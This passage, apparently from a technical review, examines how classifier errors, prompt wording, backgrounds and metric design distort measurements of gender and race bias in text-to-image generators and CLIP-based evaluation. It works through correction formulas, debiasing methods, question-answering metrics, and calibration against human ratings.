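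Lyu and colleagues also list the classifiers used in well-known audits. An early study by Bansal and colleagues used CLIP, as did *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023). *DALL-Eval* (2023) and *Stable Bias* (2023) used BLIP-2 and BLIP, which can answer questions about pictures. Other researchers have used face-analysis software such as Face++ or the FairFace classifier, a network trained on the FairFace portraits.

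*EquiSteer* (2026), which describes a method for making generators draw more varied people, still relies on CLIP for most of its measurements. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) instead uses DeepFace, a face-analysis program, and Girrbach and colleagues labelled their Stable Diffusion pictures with InternVL3, a large vision-language model.

### How classifier errors change the result

Suppose half of a generator's pictures show women, and the classifier recognises 90% of the women and 98% of the men. It correctly labels 45% of all pictures as women and wrongly labels another 1% as women. The measured share of women is therefore 46%, which makes a balanced generator appear to favour men.

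In general, let p be the true share of women and t the true-positive rate, the share of women whom the classifier labels as women. Let f be the false-positive rate, the share of men whom it labels as women. Then

measured share = p × t + (1 − p) × f.

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (measured share − f) / (t − f).

In the example, this is (0.46 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.50. The same classifier's error differs in size and direction for other generators.

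| True share of women, % | Measured share, % |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10.8 |
| 50 | 46.0 |
| 90 | 81.2 |

When women are rare, men labelled as women outnumber women labelled as men, so the measured share of women is too high. The classifier also shrinks differences between generators, multiplying them by t − f, where t is the share of women labelled as women and f is the share of men labelled as women. If t − f is 0.88, a method that raised the share of women from 10% to 50% would appear to raise it by 35.2 percentage points instead of 40.

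Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested this correction on about 2,000 Stable Diffusion pictures that people had labelled. For the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", 18.6% of the pictures showed women. CLIP's estimate was 20.3%, and the corrected estimate was 18.7%. (Calculating it from the published error rates, which are rounded, gives 18.3%.) Across four prompts, the correction reduced the average error from 5.75% to 0.44% of the true share.

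The choice of prompt mattered much more than CLIP's errors. Women appeared in 22.6% of the pictures for "one person" and in 54.8% for "a person", so two audits that each used only one of these prompts would have reached very different conclusions, however good their classifiers were.

### When the correction fails

The correction needs error rates that apply to the pictures in the audit. Teo and colleagues took theirs from celebrity photographs, on which CLIP recognised 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men. On the generated pictures that Lyu and colleagues labelled, CLIP recognised 90.15% of women and 97.45% of men, close to the rates in the example. Applying the celebrity-photograph rates to the example's 46% gives (0.46 − 0.025) / (0.998 − 0.025) = 0.447, or 44.7%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected result.

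Error rates can also vary between prompts. A helmet hides more of a firefighter's face than a suit hides of a lawyer's, so a single correction for all occupations may be wrong for both. The correction is also unstable when t and f are close, because it multiplies any error in the measured share by 1 / (t − f). With t = 0.6 and f = 0.2, a 2-point error becomes a 5-point error.

### How accurate CLIP is on gender

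Lyu and colleagues ran the most detailed test of gender labels. They generated 6,000 pictures with three models, using 100 prompts about professions, personality, activities, objects and places. Two people independently labelled each picture and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.86).

Gender could not be determined in 12.48% of the pictures, because they showed several people, nobody or no visible face. CLIP labels such pictures anyway, because it has to choose one of the two texts. Of the clear pictures, 27% showed women. At that share, CLIP's two kinds of error nearly cancel, so its error rates imply a measured share of about 26.6%.

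Results for single prompts are less accurate, because errors that cancel in the total do not cancel within each prompt. To combine the prompts, Lyu and colleagues calculated

bias score = average over prompts of |men − women| / (men + women),

which is 0 if every prompt gives equal numbers and 1 if every prompt gives only one gender. The table compares the scores from hand labels with those from several classifiers.

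| Labels from | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3 | Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.752 | 0.730 | 0.631 |
| CLIP | 0.686 | 0.701 | 0.600 |
| CLIP, confident labels only | 0.820 | 0.794 | 0.801 |
| FairFace classifier | 0.763 | 0.726 | 0.596 |
| Face detector, then CLIP | 0.756 | 0.721 | 0.628 |

Keeping only the pictures that CLIP labelled with at least 90% confidence made the bias scores less accurate. Dreamlike, the least biased model, ranked as the second most biased. The filter made CLIP's remaining labels more accurate (98.2%), but it discarded 81% of the clear pictures, leaving fewer than four per prompt. Part of the error may come from the formula, which tends to give smaller samples higher scores because they are rarely balanced. Even a perfectly fair generator would average 0.18 with 20 pictures per prompt and 0.375 with four.

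The last row shows a method that Lyu and colleagues designed. It removes pictures without a clear face or with more than one main person, and crops the rest before CLIP labels them. Its scores were within 1.3% of the hand-labelled ones. However, the researchers developed it after studying errors on the same 6,000 pictures, so it may do less well on new pictures.

Errors of this size are too small to explain large imbalances. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, DeepFace labelled 76.4% of 8,100 pictures as men. If the true share were 50%, DeepFace would have to label more than half of the women as men, even if it never mistook a man for a woman. A hand check of 50 pictures found only two disagreements, which makes such a high error rate very unlikely. The check is too small to support conclusions about occupations with a nearly equal split.

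### How accurate CLIP is on race

CLIP's accuracy on race depends heavily on the categories and the pictures. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that CLIP and the FairFace classifier both reached 95 to 96% accuracy with four race categories. The prompts named the racial group, as in "a group of three Black women". Such prompts may produce faces that are especially easy to classify, so the result may not apply to images from neutral prompts.

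*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP on labelled FairFace photographs and included Latino as a fifth category. CLIP's average accuracy across the five groups was 76.7%, but it classified only 51.6% of the 500 White faces correctly and labelled 212 of them as Latino.

If these rates applied to generated pictures, CLIP would label the people drawn by a generator that drew only White people as 52% White and 42% Latino. Onoda and colleagues summarise such shares in a fairness score that runs from 0 for a single group to 1 for equal shares. This generator should score 0 but would get about 0.33. The researchers therefore draw no conclusions from CLIP's White or Latino figures alone.

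CLIP did even worse with seven categories. In *D3G* (Hickmon, 2025), CLIP's labels for photographs of people at work matched the reference labels in 26 to 45% of cases, depending on the wording of the texts. The reference labels came from the FairFace classifier rather than people, so some mismatches may be the classifier's mistakes.

Some studies leave out the categories that are difficult for CLIP to label. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) found that CLIP labelled gender perfectly on a curated set but labelled race less reliably, so it kept only White, Black, Asian and Indian. This makes the labels more reliable, but the audit can no longer detect whether a generator leaves out Latino or Middle Eastern people.

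Newer kinds of model can make similar mistakes. According to *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026), the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 labelled 73% of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian. LaViDa-Dream, which generates answers differently, did so for 84%.

### When the choice of classifier decides the conclusion

Onoda and colleagues used three classifiers to label the same generator's pictures of people in 200 occupations. The fairness score for gender was 0.986 with CLIP, 0.994 with a vision-language model and 0.823 with the FairFace classifier. For two groups, a score of 0.986 means a split of about 51 to 49, and 0.823 means about 59 to 41. The difference may be partly because the FairFace figure leaves out pictures with no detected face.

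Pairs of classifiers agreed only modestly on race in these pictures, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.37 to 0.45. All three agreed on 53 to 80% of the pictures that the FairFace classifier labelled White, Black or Asian, but on only 14 to 26% of those it labelled Indian or Latino.

*EquiSteer* used CLIP to choose between "A photo of a person" and "A photo of a person wearing eyeglasses". By this measure, 10% of the doctors drawn by Stable Diffusion XL wore glasses. A version of BLIP, asked directly about glasses, gave a figure of 88%. CLIP tended to choose the first text, which is true of every picture, whether or not the person wears glasses.

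The difference also affected whether the paper's method, which aimed to have half of the people wear glasses, appeared to work. For a second generator, SANA-1.5, the shares moved an average of 6.8 points closer to half according to CLIP's labels, but 8.6 points further away according to BLIP's.

A classifier is a particularly unreliable measure of bias in a generator that was trained using its labels. Onoda and colleagues used CLIP's labels as the training reward and varied a setting that controls how many pictures are considered together during training. Raising it from 5 to 13 increased the fairness score for race from 0.664 to 0.703 according to CLIP, but lowered it slightly according to the other two classifiers. The training still produced a real improvement, as the score rose from 0.284 to 0.695 on pictures where all three classifiers agreed.

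As in image search, a balanced total can hide opposite biases in individual occupations. In one comparison in *EquiSteer*, the average distance from an equal gender split was 0.003 for all pictures together but 0.180 when calculated separately for each profession.

### Backgrounds and objects

A bias measurement can also depend on things in the picture other than the person. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma et al., 2025) tested this on COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE, four collections of real photographs with gender labels.

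They first trained simple classifiers to guess a person's gender from only one kind of information in a picture. Compared with 50% for chance, the classifiers were 71 to 81% accurate using a list of the objects, 58 to 66% using the background and 56 to 68% using blurred patches of colour. Using lighting, their accuracy was close to chance on three of the four collections.

They then altered the photographs by shifting the colours, changing the brightness, blacking out 10 to 30% of the objects or blurring the background. A separate check with human viewers confirmed that the changes did not affect how people recognised gender. The researchers measured bias before and after and calculated

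change in % = 100 × |original score − new score| / |original score|.

For CLIP-style models, the researchers measured bias using image search. They searched a gender-balanced set of images for texts such as "A photo of a doctor", divided the larger gender's share of the top 1,000 results by one half, and took the logarithm. For models that answer questions, such as LLaVA, they asked questions such as "Is this person selfish?" and compared how often the answer was "yes" for women and for men.

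Even the weakest changes shifted the scores by up to 43% for CLIP-style models and 175% for the question-answering models. Hirota and colleagues call the question-answering models "generative" because these models generate text, but the researchers did not test image generators.

The 43% shift is an extreme case, which came from blurring backgrounds in PHASE for CLIP ViT-B/32. Across all five CLIP-style models and four collections, the median shift from weak changes to objects or backgrounds was about 12.5%. If 600 of the top 1,000 results for "doctor" show men, a 43% shift in the score would change that number to about 555 or 649. The percentages for question-answering models can look large partly because some of the original gaps were small, although the researchers excluded those closest to zero.

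The changes also altered which models looked least biased. Masking objects, for example, moved Qwen2-VL from least biased to second most biased. Features that revealed more about gender tended to cause larger shifts, with a correlation of 0.54 for CLIP-style models and 0.31 for the others. This supports the explanation that the scores partly reflect objects and backgrounds. But blurring and masking also remove information, so a shift does not show how much of the original score was wrong.

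Hirota and colleagues consider it practically impossible to build a benchmark free of such features. They recommend publishing each bias score together with its average change under these tests. In their example, a model with a bias of 0.05 that shifts by 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a bias of 0.03 that shifts by 50%. They also suggest combining the two numbers:

combined score = bias × (1 + α × change).

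Which model looks better depends on the weight α. With α = 1, the first model gets 0.055 and the second 0.045, so the second still looks better. The formula matches the paper's example only if α is above 2.

These percentages do not carry over to an audit of an image generator, where CLIP is the measuring tool rather than the model being tested. But the same weakness could affect CLIP's labels. If CLIP treats a kitchen as a sign that the person is a woman, it will mislabel male cooks more often than male pilots, and no single correction will work for both. Auditors could check for this by blurring the backgrounds in the generated images and seeing whether the measured shares of men and women change.

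### Can anyone read gender or race from a picture?

A more basic objection is that no method can reliably infer gender or race from a picture, because both depend on how people identify as well as how they look. Girrbach and colleagues accept this for real people and recommend that future datasets let people describe themselves. But generated people have no identity, so an audit can only measure how they look to viewers, which is also what matters if the concern is that the pictures spread stereotypes.

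This answer works better for gender than for race. The annotators in the study by Lyu and colleagues mostly agreed on gender, although using only two labels excludes people who look neither male nor female. On race, the two people who checked labels for Girrbach and colleagues often disagreed about White, Latino and Middle Eastern faces, and about East and Southeast Asian faces. Their overall agreement was modest, and probably still higher than usual because the researchers had chosen the pictures using their classifier's labels.

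Methods that avoid labelling each picture solve only part of the problem. *GLEaN* (2026) describes merging all the pictures for a prompt into one composite portrait. Viewers can see at once what a typical "doctor" looks like, but they still have to judge the face themselves, and the portrait does not show how many pictures differ from it. Teo and colleagues tested a different method that compares generated faces with a balanced set of real ones. It estimated that 55.0% of one generator's faces were of women, when the true share was 64.2%. The best ordinary classifier came closer, at 61.0%.

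The objection also limits the correction for classifier errors, because that correction needs a true label for each picture. If two people disagree about whether a face is White or Latino, the correction can only adjust CLIP's figure to match the share of each group that one of them would have reported.

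## What reduces the error?

The most dependable way to compare groups is to have people rate a small random sample from each and use the ratings to correct the average scores. Changing CLIP's encoders can make image search less skewed, but no published test seems to show that it makes scores fairer. Metrics based on questions about a picture can check more of its details, but they have their own biases.

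### Removing gender from an embedding

The texts "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" share the meaning "doctor", so subtracting one embedding from the other leaves mainly a gender direction. Debiasing by projection removes the part of an embedding e that lies along this direction:

e′ = e − (e · g) g,

where g is the gender direction, scaled to length one. The method then scales e′ back to length one.

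This invented example has two dimensions, one for "doctor" and one for gender. "A male doctor" is (0.8, 0.6) and "a female doctor" is (0.8, −0.6), so the gender direction g is (0, 1). "A doctor" is (0.96, 0.28), which leans towards men. Removing gender and rescaling to length 1 turns it into (1, 0). The table shows the cosine similarity of two texts with photographs of a male doctor, at (0.8, 0.6), and a female doctor, at (0.8, −0.6).

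| Text | Gender component of the text | Male doctor | Female doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a doctor" | Kept | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| "a doctor" | Removed | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "a doctor" | Partly removed | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| "a male doctor" | Kept | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| "a male doctor" | Removed | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "a male doctor" | Partly removed | 0.92 | 0.63 |

Removing all gender information makes the score for "a doctor" fair, but it also gives "a male doctor" the same score for both photographs. The metric could then no longer detect when a caption gets the person's gender wrong.

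The "partly removed" rows use a formula from *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The formula balances the gender component that remains against the change to the embedding, each as a fraction of its largest possible value. For "a doctor", it keeps 39% of the gender component. The metric can still detect a wrong gender, but some of the bias also remains.

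The paper tests this trade-off with an image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1. After treating the text embeddings, the researchers asked for people of a stated gender, such as a male doctor, and had annotators check 500 pictures from five difficult prompts. The gender was right in 75.4% of pictures without treatment and 74.6% with partial removal. With the projection from *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023), it was right in only 53.4%, close to chance. Partial removal also lowered the average CLIP score for such prompts from 32.8 to 24.2.

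Most studies of debiased encoders measure bias with image search, usually with MaxSkew, which resembles the measure Hirota and colleagues used. MaxSkew divides the most over-represented group's share of the top results by its share of the collection, takes the logarithm, and averages it over many neutral texts. A value of 0 means no skew. On Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, Lian and colleagues reduced MaxSkew from 0.203 to 0.118. This means the most over-represented gender's share of the top results fell from about 23% above its share of the collection to about 13% above. The proportion of searches with the correct picture among the top five results fell from 91.0% to 90.4%.

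### Learned prompt tokens

Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, left both encoders unchanged and learned two artificial tokens to put before each text. During training, a small classifier predicts a person's gender from the photograph's similarities to texts such as "a photo of a smart person", and the tokens are adjusted to make these predictions fail. CLIPScore uses the same similarities, so the method at least targets the quantity that determines the score.

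Training the tokens only to defeat the classifier reduced MaxSkew on FairFace from 0.233 to 0.073, but the share of Flickr searches with the correct picture among the top five also fell, from 85.9% to 64.2%. Adding CLIP's ordinary matching loss, using Flickr captions, gave a MaxSkew of 0.113 and raised search accuracy to 88.5%. Tokens trained with the matching loss alone reached 90.6%, so removing the bias lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

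The tokens also worked less well on photographs from a dataset they weren't trained on. Tokens trained on UTKFace, another collection of faces, reduced MaxSkew on FairFace by only 8%, compared with 69% for tokens trained on FairFace. A metric has to score people in all kinds of scenes, so results on cropped faces are weak evidence that the tokens would make it fairer.

### Balanced training data

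Changing the training data addresses the bias earlier. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 models on original and balanced versions of a web dataset. Their balancing algorithm dropped about 10% of the image-text pairs so that women and men appeared equally often and gender no longer correlated with occupation. Because they trained models on both versions, their results are direct evidence that data imbalance causes part of CLIP's gender bias.

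Balancing the training data reduced both the general preference for the label "man" over "woman" on pictures that give no evidence of gender and the link between gender and occupation. The general preference depended mostly on the data used last in training, so balancing only the final 10% of training had a large effect. The occupation link changed gradually with the share of training on balanced data, so a short round of fine-tuning would not remove it.

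The researchers also tried removing links between gender and related objects, such as briefcases and computers. This reduced the general preference further but made the occupation link worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

Balancing the data made the model better at classifying images but worse at matching them with captions. The algorithm had removed many image-caption pairs showing people, who appear in over 40% of COCO's images but few of ImageNet's. The worse matching matters for evaluation because scoring a caption is more like matching than classification.

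The loss disappeared when the researchers trained SigLIP on data from which they had also removed poorly matching pairs. The correct caption was then among the top five for 87.1% of COCO pictures, compared with 86.0% without balancing. To measure the occupation link, they showed the model one man and one woman and had it pick which one had a given job. For the most biased occupation, the gap between how often it picked each gender fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on FairFace, so about three-quarters of the gap remained. The filter for poorly matching pairs relied on similarity scores from existing models, so it could reproduce those models' biases in which pairs it kept.

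### Debiasing only some texts

The newest approach is to debias CLIP only for sensitive searches. In *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) first find the picture closest to a search text. They then compare the picture's similarity to that text with its average similarity to texts naming demographic groups. If the difference is below 0.02, the method treats the search as sensitive and adjusts the text encoder for a few steps, rewarding good matches and a balanced mix of people. It resets the encoder before the next search.

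On FACET, which shows people in varied scenes, the new method reduced MaxSkew for gender from 0.478 to 0.053. The method in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024), which debiases both encoders, reduced it only to 0.456, although it did well on faces. For age, the new method barely changed MaxSkew on FACET (0.744 to 0.742).

In a test on age, selective debiasing left almost the same skew as debiasing every input, but ImageNet accuracy was 70.4% instead of 54.0%. The original model's accuracy was 68.3%, but most of the gain over it came from using a larger CLIP model to calculate the reward. With a reward model of the same size as the original, accuracy in the gender test was 68.7%. The method is slow, taking 25 times as long as CLIP for ordinary searches and 104 times as long for sensitive ones.

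This design does not carry over easily to CLIPScore because it balances people across a pool of up to 1,024 candidate pictures, while CLIPScore compares one picture with one caption. The design also adjusts the encoder separately for each text, so scores for different captions may not be comparable. *SANER* (2024) describes a simpler selective method, an extra layer trained on about 170,000 COCO captions about people. It changes only texts that don't mention the person's group, so "a male doctor" would stay unchanged.

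Researchers disagree about which of CLIP's encoders to debias. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) found that debiasing only the image encoder removed almost as much of the gender gap as debiasing both, but Lian and colleagues got clearly better results from debiasing both. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) reports that the better choice differs between versions of CLIP.

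The main tests of all these methods use image search, classification or generation. They don't show whether a debiased encoder's scores match people's caption ratings more closely, or whether it scores captions about women and men equally well. Researchers could check this by rerunning the 2023 test by Qiu and colleagues with each debiased encoder.

### Asking questions about the picture

Another remedy is to replace cosine similarity with questions about the image. TIFA (Text-to-Image Faithfulness Evaluation) uses a language model to turn the prompt into questions with expected answers. A second model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of answers that match the expected ones. DSG (Davidsonian Scene Graph) works the same way but also records which questions depend on others.

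Suppose the prompt is "a purple dog lying in a flower bed" and the answering model gives these answers:

| Question | Answer | Counts in TIFA | Counts in DSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | No | No | No |
| Is the dog purple? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is there a flower bed? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the dog lying in the flower bed? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Score | | 0.75 | 0.25 |

VQAScore asks just one question, about the whole text:

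VQAScore = P("yes" | picture, question containing the text).

VQAScore's answering model processes the picture and the full sentence together, so it does not have to compress each into a single vector. This probably helps explain why VQAScore does much better than CLIPScore on Winoground, where word order decides which caption is correct.

Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *What makes a good metric?*, found a weakness in the questions such metrics use. The expected answer is nearly always "yes" or the first option in a list, and models that answer questions about pictures tend to favour these answers. A program that always printed "yes" could therefore get a high score without processing the picture.

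The researchers tested this by replacing the answering model with a language model that was given only the questions. Its scores were just below the original model's. But when they paired the questions with random pictures, the original model's scores fell sharply. So the metrics do use the picture, but a high score alone is poor evidence that the picture is correct.

A tendency to answer "yes" also shrinks the score gap between generators. Suppose generator A meets 90% of the requirements, generator B meets 70%, and the answering model outputs "yes" for 60% of the unmet ones. Their scores will be 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.96 and 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88, so the gap falls from 20 points to 8. Adding questions whose correct answer is "no" would expose the tendency.

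Ross and colleagues also found correlations of −0.92 to −0.97 between the number of questions and the score on COCO prompts. They probably go too far in suggesting that the questions alone may be enough to predict the score. On Winoground, they don't mark a correlation of −0.54 as significant, although it would be if it covered all 769 pictures. The correlations therefore seem to compare averages for each number of questions, which hide the differences between individual pictures.

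The study left out every prompt that mentions people, so it provides no evidence on social bias. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that VQAScore also links occupations with women or men, so replacing CLIPScore with it does not remove that bias.

### Large models as judges

A large vision-language model can also grade a picture directly, following written instructions. These models judge many details better than CLIPScore does, but some of the same irrelevant features affect their scores. In the tests by Agarwal and colleagues, for example, culture words and moved objects affected GPT-5's scores almost as strongly as they affected CLIPScore.

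Two benchmarks test for further biases of this kind. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025) tests large vision-language models (LVLMs) that score generated images. Its changes to the images include writing a word from the prompt, such as "Cat", on the picture and applying a beauty filter to a face. These changes test for biases similar to CLIP's bias towards writing and the preference models' bias towards attractive faces, but in a different kind of model.

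*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tests whether judges use all the information they receive. It replaces the picture with a black one, deletes the question, or adds an unrelated picture to a task that needs none. A judge that gives an answer the same high score when the picture is black is grading the text alone. Developers can run these checks on their own judge before relying on it, and again whenever they change the model or the instructions.

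### Reporting by group and testing matched pairs

Researchers can report scores by group, which takes much less work than building a new metric. For each group, they give the average score, the number of pictures and the margin of error. Readers can then see when one generator scores lower only because it draws a low-scoring group more often. They still can't tell whether a group's low score comes from the metric or from worse pictures.

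Matched pairs of captions, like those in the test by Qiu and colleagues, can separate these causes if the groups' pictures are similar in size, clarity and background. When a test compares pictures, the correct one should show a typical subject as often as an unusual one. Otherwise a metric can pass by favoring one kind of subject, as ProtoScore might.

Such a test needs many pairs to detect a small gap. If accuracy is about 85% and each group has 200 pairs, the margin of error for the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a smaller gap could be due to chance.

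### Correcting an average with human ratings

Human ratings can remove metric bias from a group's average even if people rate only some of the pictures. The metric scores a large set, and people also rate a separate random sample from the same group. The correction is

corrected average = average automatic score in the large set + average of (human rating − automatic score) in the rated sample.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this approach in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. It is closely related to the difference estimator, an older method from survey statistics. The standard error is

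√(s² / N + d² / n),

where s is the standard deviation of the automatic scores, N is the size of the large set, d is the standard deviation of the differences between human and automatic scores, and n is the number of rated pictures.

Suppose a generator draws 2,000 kitchens for Europe and 2,000 for Africa, and people rate another 100 for each region. Both scores run from 0 to 1, with s = 0.10 and d = 0.15. The margins in the table are 95% intervals. All the numbers are invented.

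| | Europe | Africa | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average automatic score | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 ± 0.006 |
| Average human rating minus automatic score | +0.01 | +0.08 | |
| Corrected average | 0.81 ± 0.03 | 0.78 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.04 |

The automatic scores seemed to show a large gap with little uncertainty. After correction, the gap is much smaller and could be zero. The gap's margin of error is now wider but more realistic, because the original margin covered only random error and not bias. To reduce it to 0.02, people would have to rate about 480 pictures per region.

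The automatic scores help here only if they track human ratings fairly well. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.20, each region's margin of error would be 0.039 with the 100 ratings alone and 0.030 with the correction. The lower figure assumes a correlation of about 0.69 between ratings and scores. With a correlation of 0.3, about what Nayak and colleagues found for the best metrics on cultural prompts, the margin would be 0.038, so the scores would barely reduce the error.

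The correction also assumes that the raters are right. People from each region should rate the pictures of that region, since outsiders may accept stereotypes. For faces, raters should be instructed to judge image quality rather than go by personal taste, which reduces the attractiveness bias but does not remove it. Mannering and colleagues also found some evidence that people ranked trustworthy-looking faces higher, with no clear difference between the two sets of instructions.

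### Which remedy for which use?

For ranking systems, a question-answering metric or a tested judge is usually better than CLIPScore, especially when prompts contain several objects. Developers should report results by group and have people rate a sample when the leading systems are close. For captions with reliable human references, adding CIDEr takes fewer resources. Invariance-calibrated scoring is less useful for social bias because it can only lower scores. Individual scores can still be wrong even when the ranking is good.

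Correction with human ratings is the best choice for comparing groups, because it works even when the cause of the metric's bias is unknown. It corrects only group averages, and only for the groups and kind of pictures in the rated sample. A new generator therefore needs new ratings, and scores for any group that wasn't separated in the analysis stay biased.

Training a generator requires a score for every picture, so the individual scores have to improve, and correcting an average does not help. *AutoDebias* (2025) is a rare test of different encoders in this role. When its method for reducing a generator's bias used FG-CLIP, a version of CLIP that recognises finer details, the rate of biased pictures was 20.4%, compared with 32 to 33% for two standard versions. FG-CLIP is not a debiased encoder, so the result shows that the choice of encoder matters but not that debiasing an encoder would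 help.

Question answering can also provide the reward. Gao and colleagues automatically generated questions from a list of the objects, attributes and relations in each prompt. Training with this reward gave results 5% better than training with CLIP-based rewards on DPG-Bench, a test of how well pictures follow detailed prompts. DPG-Bench also breaks prompts into objects and relations, so part of the gain may come from the reward's similarity to the test. The comparison did not measure social bias, so developers who use any of these rewards should compare the people in the generator's pictures before and after training, using human labels or a classifier not used in the reward.
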